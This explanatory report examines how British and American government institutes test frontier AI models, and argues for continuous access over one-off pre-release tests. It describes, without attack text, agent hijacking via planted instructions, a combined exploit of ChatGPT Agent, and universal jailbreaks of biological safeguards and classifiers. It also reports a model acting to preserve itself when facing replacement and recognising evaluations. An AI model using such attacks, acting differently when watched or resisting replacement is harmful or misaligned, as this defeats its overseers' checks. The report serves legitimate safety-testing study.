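# Continuous government access to frontier AI models as an alternative to one-off tests before release

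## How governments test a model before release, and why the result ages

Since 2023 the governments of the United Kingdom and the United States have each run an institute that tests frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their time. The testers measure what a model can do in fields where misuse could cause serious harm, such as hacking and biology. They also try to get past its safeguards against misuse, which include trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Both institutes began with one-off tests, in which an institute assesses a single near-final version of a model during a fixed period before launch and stops when the model comes out. With continuous access, an institute keeps its access from one version to the next and can test again whenever the developer changes something. How much this would add depends on how soon the result of a single test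 stops being accurate for the product people use.

### The two institutes

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025. At the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed to have their models tested. UK AISI reported in February 2024 that its pre-release tests had begun, and in April it signed a partnership with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share findings.

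The American body dates from November 2023, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), following an executive order by President Biden, and sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The new centre was to be industry's main contact in government for testing, and to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

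By November 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's page for CAISSI, its mission still includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It also includes assessing adversaries' systems and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Neither country's institute now has "safety" in its name, though both still test models.

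The American institute gets access to models through separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 29 August 2024. Each company was to provide its major new models before and after public release, as NIST explained in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, and the institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They provided for access after release from the start, but the joint tests that the two institutes published later that year were one-off exercises.

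### One test, step by step

Those joint tests covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. Such a test begins when the developer supplies a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training or updating. For some capability tests, the developer may also supply a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed, so that testers do not mistake a refusal for an inability to do the task.

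US AISI and UK AISI (2024), in their technical report on Sonnet, describe four stages of work. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a development set of tasks and read through the results by hand, looking for faults that might have held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments to remove those faults, ran the full set of tests, and finally reviewed and wrote up the results, correcting a few remaining bugs. The trial runs matter because a model can look weaker than it is when the testers' software mishandles its commands. In the report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe returning to the development set after the full run and then running all the tests again.

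Much of the testing treated the model as an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model returns text that ends in a proposed action. The software carries out the action in an isolated computing environment, adds the outcome to the record and sends everything back. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit, which was 100 messages per attempt in the American cyber test of o1. Other tests were sets of questions, and scientific experts also watched the models work. The institutes also red-teamed Sonnet, meaning they made authorised attempts to find failures so that its developer could fix them.

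The Sonnet and o1 tests both covered biology, cyber skills, and software and AI development, but only the Sonnet test covered safeguards. The institutes compared each model with several already on the market. The table draws on NIST's two public summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Measure | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
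|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges solved (US, 40 tasks) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improvement made to machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Each model beat the best comparison model on some of these measures and trailed it on others. Sonnet's widest lead was 12 percentage points, on general reasoning. o1's only lead was 10 points, on the cyber challenges, where it solved three cryptography problems that no comparison model had solved. US AISI tested Sonnet's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. UK AISI also used some of its own and found that testers could routinely get round the safeguards.

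The scores also depend on how the testers set up the test. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57 per cent on the machine-learning tasks in its own test. Weeks later it was one of the comparison models for o1, and none of those models averaged more than 49 per cent on what seem to be the same tasks. The testers may have changed their agent software or scoring in between, the released Sonnet may have differed from the pre-release version, or chance may have played a part, but the cause cannot be determined from the two summaries.

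Both companies received the findings before launch. The results became public 28 days after release for Sonnet and 13 days after release for o1. In both reports, the institutes declined to judge whether the model was safe or appropriate to release, so the decision stayed with the developer.

### How short the window can be

The institutes say they had access for a "limited period" in both 2024 tests, but don't give the number of days. In a later test, UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute had less than a week with it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, includes a summary that UK AISI supplied "on fairly short notice".

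In those few days UK AISI tested how the snapshot behaved in invented scenarios, including some in which it was due for replacement. It acted to preserve its current state 1.9 times less often than Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Claude Opus 4.1. But its outputs contained unprompted remarks about being in an evaluation 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 and 1.6 per cent for the two older models. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. UK AISI called its findings preliminary, and would have needed further experiments to work out how much of the improvement was real.

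The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is close to the 30-day window in the American arrangements of 2026. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they can apply existing methods but seldom have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer window, such as the code's 20 business days, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version tested thoroughly is too different from the one customers get.

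Even a hurried test before release can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has had the chance to misuse it, which later testing cannot do. This matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) the developer publishes for anyone to download, because nobody can recall those copies. The launch date gives the testers and the developer a deadline, and the findings arrive while the developer can still strengthen a filter or postpone the release. Charnock and colleagues add that short testing windows fit release schedules and make modest demands on a company's staff. They also point out that without any access before launch, outsiders cannot find dangerous abilities until the public already has them.

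### Why the result ages

The tested model can already differ from the released one on launch day. The o1 checkpoint that the institutes received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version, and it had faults in tool calling and output formatting. The testers built workarounds, but warned that a version better tuned for tool use might score higher on many of the tests. By contrast, Anthropic compared the Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshots with the final model and found no significant differences on the qualities that it or the outside testers had studied. However, Anthropic made that comparison itself, and an institute whose access ends at launch cannot check such a finding.

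After launch the developer may change the model, sometimes without changing its name. "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" referred to one model in June 2024 and to another from October, which buyers could tell apart by the date in the technical identifier. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that UK AISI had tested a near-final version of the June model. The October model then needed a new joint test. Smaller revisions attract less notice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for the latest versions of older models and cautions that these may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. Part of that difference is ordinary variation between test runs, but the caution also implies that models can change after launch.

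Safeguards can change faster still, because many of them sit outside the model. In OpenAI's products, for example, the instructions that accompany each conversation include the rules on when GPT-5.5 must ask the user before taking a risky action on a computer. OpenAI can rewrite these rules quickly, without retraining the model. In spring 2026, UK AISI's red-teamers found a GPT-5.5 jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. It took six hours to develop, The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version held, Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The published finding therefore describes safeguards that OpenAI has since replaced, and is not reliable evidence about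 the new ones.

A model can also become more capable without being changed, when someone connects it to new tools. In the Sonnet test, the model alone did significantly worse than human experts in all but one category of multiple-choice questions about practical biology. Once US AISI gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The testers attached those tools themselves, but they could hardly anticipate everything that outside programmers would build in the following year. On a public benchmark of software engineering tasks, UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best externally built scaffolds (software around a model that lets it use tools or break up a task) raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap has narrowed since, and UK AISI is unsure why.

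Extra computing power can also let a model do more than it did in a test. Users who can easily check an answer may let a model try a task many times and keep the one success. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A model that solves a task one time in twenty therefore has a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and an over 99 per cent chance in a hundred. Real gains are smaller when the model cannot solve some tasks at all. o1 solved 35 per cent of the American cyber challenges on an average single attempt, and 45 per cent when the testers counted any success in ten attempts. In both 2024 tests, the institutes spent much less on running the models than a human would have cost for the same work, and they warned that their results might understate what the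 models could do.

Later work supports this warning. In two studies from 2026, one with the security company Irregular, UK AISI found that agents solve more tasks when testers raise the limit on computing, and that the limit even affects how fast the whole field appears to advance. Developers now sell the extra computing as a product. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but runs more computation in parallel, and OpenAI tests it separately where it judges that the extra power could change the risk. Users also have far more time than testers. The Effective Altruism Forum post on the June 2024 Sonnet objected that testers with shallow access might miss a dangerous ability that users would eventually find, using that extra time and techniques yet to be invented. That autumn, the institutes conceded much the same about their own tests and planned longer evaluations after release.

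### One model under four arrangements

Suppose a company releases a model in February. In April it trains the model further on programming and releases the new version under the same name. In June it loosens a filter that had been blocking ordinary chemistry homework. In August it connects the model to a web browser, and by November prices have fallen enough that customers leave the model working on a single problem overnight.

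A government institute limited to a one-off test might study a checkpoint for perhaps two weeks in January and give the company its findings. In December, its report would still describe the January checkpoint. Staff could test the current version through an ordinary subscription, but filters would hide some of what the model can do, and usage limits might leave them with too few results to draw firm conclusions.

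Standing access is access that persists between releases under an agreement or a law, whether or not the testers use it. The institute's login still works in April. If the company adds each new version to the same application programming interface (API) as it appears, the institute has rolling API access. But staff who are busy with another company's launch may not test the April version until the autumn, and they will learn nothing from their access to it in the meantime.

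For continuous assessment, the institute needs standing access and people to use it across versions and after release. In April they might repeat the programming and cyber tests and leave most of the biology tests for later. Testing an updated model mainly on what has changed since the last fully tested version is called difference-focused reassessment. They would attack the looser filter in June, test the model with its browser in August, and rerun their old tests with a higher computing limit in November. The nearest real examples date from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic worked with both institutes to find and fix security weaknesses, as NIST reported in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

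In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents. They could learn of the April update in March, while the company was still planning it. They could ask the engineers why they had loosened the filter, read the company's own test results, and examine a stronger version of the model that the company used only in-house.

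## OpenAI's work with the two institutes in 2025

In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI each worked with OpenAI on a project that went beyond a one-off test. CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on its user's behalf. UK AISI spent the summer attacking the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping someone make a biological weapon. The main account of both projects is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), published on 12 September, the same day as a parallel account from Anthropic.

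### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It can use websites, run programs, and read a user's files through connections to services such as Google Drive. Users can let it act on sites where they are logged in, so anyone who took control of the agent might be able to use those logins too.

One way to take control is agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read while working. Agents usually receive their developer's instructions and outside data as a single input, and may follow instructions from the wrong part of it. CAISI had studied the problem in January 2025, when it was still US AISI. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack on an agent running the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from both institutes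 then designed attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81 per cent of the time on tasks not used to develop it. The new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated settings. A test that uses only known attacks can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

OpenAI had given ChatGPT Agent several defences against hijacking. It trained the model to ignore planted instructions, added monitors and filters, restricted the agent's internet connections, switched off ChatGPT's memory, and made the agent ask before taking certain actions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the model ignored planted instructions in 95 per cent of one set of tests with its visual browser. When the instructions told it to actively send out sensitive data, it resisted only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for an older OpenAI agent. The 95 and 67 per cent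 figures are for the model without its other protections. Several outside cybersecurity organisations also tested the product during development by attacking it.

CAISI had been measuring the cyber and biological abilities of OpenAI's models for more than a year, but the partnership had not tested the security of an agent product before. CAISI first used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system's parts fit together, then red-teamed the released product and found two new vulnerabilities.

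CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.) On further analysis, the team found that it could bypass those protections by combining the two traditional software flaws with agent hijacking. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. The testers had used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. They reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

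A defence that stops an attack half the time gives little protection if the attacker can try again. In the earlier hijacking experiments, CAISI raised the number of attempts from one to 25, and the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57 to 80 per cent.

OpenAI credits the discovery to a team with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents. A specialist in only one field might have stopped when the flaws looked harmless. OpenAI does not report that CAISI tested the fix. NIST published no findings of its own in its 25 September announcement, which referred readers to the companies' posts.

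### UK AISI and the biological safeguards

ChatGPT Agent was the first release that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning it might meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but added stronger safeguards as a precaution.

These safeguards work in layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers about other biology that could be misused. A fast classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, picks out content about biology. It passes that content to a monitor, a second model that reasons about whether a response is safe to show. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for users who seek dangerous information, and OpenAI can ban those users.

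No single layer is reliable. In OpenAI's own tests, the trained model responded safely to 88 per cent of challenging prompts written by red-teamers with relevant doctorates, and the monitor caught 84 per cent of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. If the two layers failed independently at those rates, about 2 per cent of such prompts would get past both. But attackers search for prompts that defeat every layer, and average rates are a poor guide to how hard those prompts are to find.

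UK AISI's testers carried out this search themselves, looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a wide range of malicious requests. OpenAI expects that anyone using a model to build a biological weapon would need the model's help for weeks or months, so a method that works throughout would be much more useful to them than a trick that produces one forbidden answer.

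The work began in May 2025, and OpenAI did not tie it to any one launch. It gave UK AISI much more than a customer gets:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not yet released
- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, which covers what the safeguards are supposed to block
- the monitors' chains of thought, the reasoning that a monitor writes out before it reaches a verdict
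- the option of having selected safeguards and enforcement measures switched off, so that testers could examine one part of the system at a time.

UK AISI's testers could read the monitor's reasoning, see how close they had come to getting past it, and adjust their next attempt. An ordinary user whose request fails learns only that something blocked it. OpenAI also disabled account bans for the testers, so they could continue after many failures.

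UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and UK AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week, often with the technical staff who could deal with a particular problem. OpenAI also built special test configurations in response to UK AISI's findings. Some tests covered individual model responses and others covered the whole product.

This work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, for example where UK AISI had found settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI also corrected how its systems applied its usage policies and trained its classifiers further on specific weaknesses. UK AISI had collected universal jailbreaks against the monitors, some found by hand and some with automated methods, and OpenAI used them both to improve the monitors and to measure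 the improvement. If the same attacks served both purposes, a better score might only mean that the monitors had learned to recognise those attacks. Further testing with new attacks is a better check.

The first rounds used OpenAI's older o3 model and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, the government testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reported at launch that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system for further testing.

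OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's trained refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting content for all but one jailbreak, which got past every layer of protection. OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card. CAISI also tested GPT-5, under a newly signed agreement that covered evaluations before and after release.

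OpenAI reports that UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. Towards the end, a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many moderation flags. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI confirmed that its evaluations had benefited from in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but did not give its own assessment of how much the safeguards had improved.

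A comparison in UK AISI's trends report later in the year fits that view. It covered two leading systems released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known attack needed 10 minutes to get past the older system's biological safeguards. Getting past the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. UK AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It does not name the two systems, so readers cannot tell whether either came from OpenAI.

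Xander Davies's team at UK AISI worked on both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) attributed progress against jailbreaks more to companies' investment in specific defences than to models becoming smarter. These defences are narrow. On one model, his team needed about five hours to break the biological safeguards but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Davies expects attackers to keep improving, as his own team did each time the defenders made progress.

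### Did the extra time make the difference?

OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". The summer's results are consistent with this, but they don't show how much of the value came from the collaboration being ongoing. UK AISI had more time than in a one-off test, but also deeper access and more help from OpenAI's engineers. No comparable team tested the same safeguards with just one of these advantages.

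The repeated rounds needed a long schedule because testers can only attack a repair after the developer has made it, and most one-off tests end before then. The schedule also let UK AISI follow the safeguards from one model to the next. UK AISI began with o3, and attacks from that work later exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI did not repeat its own tests of them before the launch. The flaws UK AISI had found in the monitors before July, and OpenAI's repairs, therefore mattered for GPT-5 too.

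CAISI's discovery seems to have needed less time. OpenAI dates that collaboration to July and released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July, so if the work ended that month, CAISI spent at most two weeks on the released product, no longer than many one-off tests. But CAISI needed a complete product to attack, because its method depended on how the model and the surrounding software worked together. A finished version supplied before launch might have worked as well, provided OpenAI changed nothing important afterwards. CAISI also needed permission, since OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers from bypassing its protections.

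Deeper access probably contributed most to the attacks on the monitors, because UK AISI could read their reasoning. Deeper access can also improve a short test. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, assessed GPT-5 before release. OpenAI reports that METR believed background information from the company had made it much more confident in its conclusions than in earlier pre-release evaluations. METR studied the model's abilities, not its safeguards, but its experience suggests that a developer could get some of the benefit of a long collaboration by sharing more during a short one.

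Several other groups tested the same biological safeguards that summer in shorter exercises. They included FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, and participants in an online red-teaming arena run by the company Gray Swan. The table draws on OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

| Testers | Product | Effort | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red-teamers with biosafety-relevant doctorates | ChatGPT Agent | Not published | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds |
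| FAR.AI | ChatGPT Agent | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biology | GPT-5 | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 reported jailbreaks, three of them with practically useful content that the monitor would have blocked |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities and one potential full bypass with much poorer answers |
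| Gray Swan participants | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports, which OpenAI grouped into six types of jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Both | May to August, hours not published | More than a dozen vulnerability reports, including one jailbreak that beat every layer of GPT-5's safeguards |

FAR.AI's work on GPT-5 is the closest comparison. OpenAI reports that FAR.AI found no jailbreak that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality answers. FAR.AI goes further in its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), writing that its team "managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before release. Both statements could be true if the bypass lowered the quality of the answers. Either way, one week of outside testing found a serious weakness early enough for OpenAI to address it before launch. UK AISI's best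 jailbreak was more dangerous because it did not reduce the quality of the answers, but the difference could be due to the testers' skill, their access or the hours they spent.

A fairer comparison would give equally skilled teams the same system, some for two weeks and others for three months, and give half of each group the deeper access. Counting each team's reports would not be enough, because a high count can reflect either hard work or weak safeguards. Measuring how long a fresh team needed to break the repaired system would be more useful. UK AISI's comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours uses this kind of measure, but neither UK AISI nor OpenAI has published such figures for OpenAI's safeguards at the beginning and end of the summer. OpenAI patched the flaws it knew about, but that doesn't show how hard the next one will be to find. OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover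 new universal jailbreaks after release.

Cost matters as well. The specialists who spent the summer on one company's biological safeguards had less time for other companies' models.

Outsiders also have to rely largely on what OpenAI chose to publish. The two institutes issued only short confirmations and pointed to the companies' posts. OpenAI had good reason to leave out technical details that could help attackers, and it kept a fuller safeguards report private. But readers cannot tell how many repairs failed at the first attempt, whether OpenAI rejected any of UK AISI's findings, or whether the last GPT-5 jailbreak still worked after the patch. OpenAI did publish some unflattering facts, including that this jailbreak was still unpatched at launch.

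OpenAI uses contracts to control what other outside testers publish. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviews and approves publications by third-party assessors to protect confidential information and check accuracy. Its sample contract terms require written approval and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI discusses its work with the government institutes separately, so the same terms may not apply to them.

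### Inside knowledge and real attackers

OpenAI argues that UK AISI could find some failures in its safeguards that malicious users would have much more trouble finding, so the institute's success in breaking them could make them look weaker than they are in practice. Unlike UK AISI, OpenAI says, real attackers cannot read the monitors' reasoning or study the design of the safeguards, and they risk losing their accounts. OpenAI also argues that, by the end of the summer, anyone developing a universal attack would probably have set off enough flags to get banned before finishing.

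OpenAI has some evidence that its bans work. During the tests of ChatGPT Agent, it sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process, which queued every active red-teamer for human review. OpenAI's staff then banned their accounts. However, red-teamers who ask about weapons all day are easier to spot than someone who spreads a few questions over several months and accounts. OpenAI also hasn't published how many dangerous answers the red-teamers obtained before their bans. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the safeguards but said that perhaps the most critical open question was how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop malicious users in practice.

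OpenAI's argument also applies more to people who develop an attack than to those who copy one, because most of the flags come from failed attempts during development, which someone who finds a working jailbreak online can skip. The attack that took UK AISI's expert only 10 minutes was already public. OpenAI tries to limit this risk by watching social media for new jailbreaks, paying researchers who report them, and patching them quickly. Protection against copied attacks therefore depends on whether OpenAI finds and fixes a public jailbreak before many people have used it.

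A government test can also understate the danger, because attackers have far more time than testers and can share what works.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a way to estimate real risk from a red team's results. The method is to record how much effort red-teamers need to get answers to harmful requests, use this to estimate how much effort real misusers would need, and then estimate how much harm they could be expected to cause with the model's help. If evading the safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save, the model is of little use to them. Misusers' effort is harder to estimate when the red-teamers have inside knowledge. Seven hours of work by an expert who can read the monitor's reasoning might correspond to 20 hours for an equally skilled outsider, or to 200, and OpenAI has published no figure for the difference.

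How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Inside knowledge is an advantage when the aim is to find and fix flaws, because testers can uncover more of them in the same time. UK AISI's arrangement in 2025 mainly served this aim. To estimate what criminals could do, testers should also try the finished product through ordinary accounts, with the bans switched on.

OpenAI has since taken a more balanced position on the second. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that a test of safeguards should match the attackers it is meant to represent. A test can understate the danger if it ignores the attackers' resources, including software they build for the attack, and can overstate it if the testers have too large a budget. OpenAI's example is UK AISI's later work on GPT-5.5, in which the testers strengthened their jailbreak with software they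 had built using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which its customers can also use.

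## Anthropic's work with the two institutes

Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its safeguards, then newer ones as it improved them. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this voluntary work began with consultations and grew over about a year. The institutes later had access to Anthropic's systems at several stages of model development, so they could keep testing.

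When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Both institutes tested several versions of these filters on models including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which followed in August. They found weaknesses both before and after release.

### How the filters work

A classifier of this kind is a separate AI model, usually much smaller than Claude. One classifier screens what the user sends and another screens what Claude writes. Each scores how likely the text is to contain something forbidden, and the system blocks the response if the score is too high.

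The "constitution" is a written description of what the classifiers should allow and forbid in a field such as chemical weapons. Anthropic uses a language model to generate many example conversations from this description, then trains the classifiers on them. If a new danger appears, staff can amend the description and generate new examples without retraining Claude.

The hardest choice is what score should trigger a block. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 95 malicious ones, miss five and block about 5,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting would catch some of the five it missed, but would also block many more harmless requests.

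In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, which may unblock only requests that were never very dangerous.

Besides the filters, Anthropic's May 2025 summary of the safeguards lists more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreak attempts after the conversation, and exemptions from the filters for some users.

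### Patches and a redesign

Red-teamers had earlier spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the filters without finding a universal jailbreak in the fields it protected. The government testers found several, but they worked on different versions and had much more inside information, so the results don't show that they were better attackers.

Anthropic responded to most of the findings by repairing its existing filters. Instructions hidden in a conversation could mislead early classifiers, and Anthropic patched that weakness. Testers also disguised harmful text so that the filters missed it, and Anthropic improved its detection. Near the end of the period, the testers built software that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

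Another universal jailbreak exposed a fault in the design. Anthropic could have blocked only that attack, but others might have exploited the same fault, so it chose to "fundamentally restructure" the safeguard architecture. Anthropic doesn't say when this happened, how long it took or what the new design looked like.

A finding like that is hard to act on a few days before a launch. Engineers have to redesign the filter, retrain it, measure how many harmless requests it now blocks and make sure it runs fast enough for customers. Someone then has to attack the new version, which may have new weaknesses. The company can postpone the launch, or it can block the known attack, launch on time and rebuild the filter later. By then, testers in a one-off test would no longer have access to check it.

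Even a narrow fix can take more than a few days. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-access model with strict cyber safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model for vetted organisations. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government restricted both models. Anthropic and the government reviewed the report, and Anthropic trained a new classifier against that one technique. The models became available again after about two and a half weeks.

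Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

### What Anthropic learned about access

Anthropic gave the testers a range of configurations, from unprotected models to models with every safeguard switched on. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger and stronger defences. They could also compare a jailbroken model's answers with those of a helpful-only version. If the jailbroken model's answers are much worse, the jailbreak is less useful to an attacker.

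Anthropic also gave the testers information on the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses, internal safeguards reports and the detailed content policy, including specific requests that the filters should block. This saved them from rediscovering what Anthropic already knew. They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked.

During critical phases, the teams were in daily contact and often held detailed technical discussions. The institutes also questioned Anthropic's reasoning about risk, including what evidence it needed, how it monitored released models and how quickly it could respond to problems.

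Anthropic concluded that single evaluations have value, but that sustained work lets outside teams learn a system well enough to find more complex weaknesses. The automated attack offers some support for this, since the testers' software started from a jailbreak they already had. So does a later case, in which Trajectory Labs, a company that tests safeguards for Anthropic, took five days to adapt its attack on an early version of Fable 5's filters to the version that Anthropic launched. A team starting from nothing in the final week would probably have needed longer.

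Anthropic also recommends public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Bounties attract many people with different ideas, while specialists can look for subtler problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that participants in the public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours on similar safeguards around an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They completed two of the simpler tasks and found no universal jailbreak. The card also reports that a private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

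UK AISI took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it through a long task from start to finish. The bounties counted only completed tasks, so their results are not directly comparable with UK AISI's. Bounty participants also had no API access for automated attacks and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Some of UK AISI's apparent advantage may therefore come from better tools and an easier measure of success.

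### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested what | CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent; UK AISI tested biological safeguards | Both institutes tested Constitutional Classifiers |
| Stage | Prototypes and released products | Early versions of the filters, before and after release |
| Deepest access | Monitors' written reasoning, helpful-only models, safeguards switched off on request | Live classifier scores, helpful-only models, configurations from unprotected to fully protected |
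| Pace | Meetings about once a week with UK AISI | Daily contact in critical phases |
| Published results | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an attack that worked about half the time, a fix within one business day, more than a dozen reports from UK AISI | Five groups of findings, with no success rates, repair times or total |

Anthropic had both institutes work on the same filters, while OpenAI gave each a separate problem. A second team can find what the first one missed, but readers can't tell whether the second team added much here, because Anthropic credits the findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute made them.

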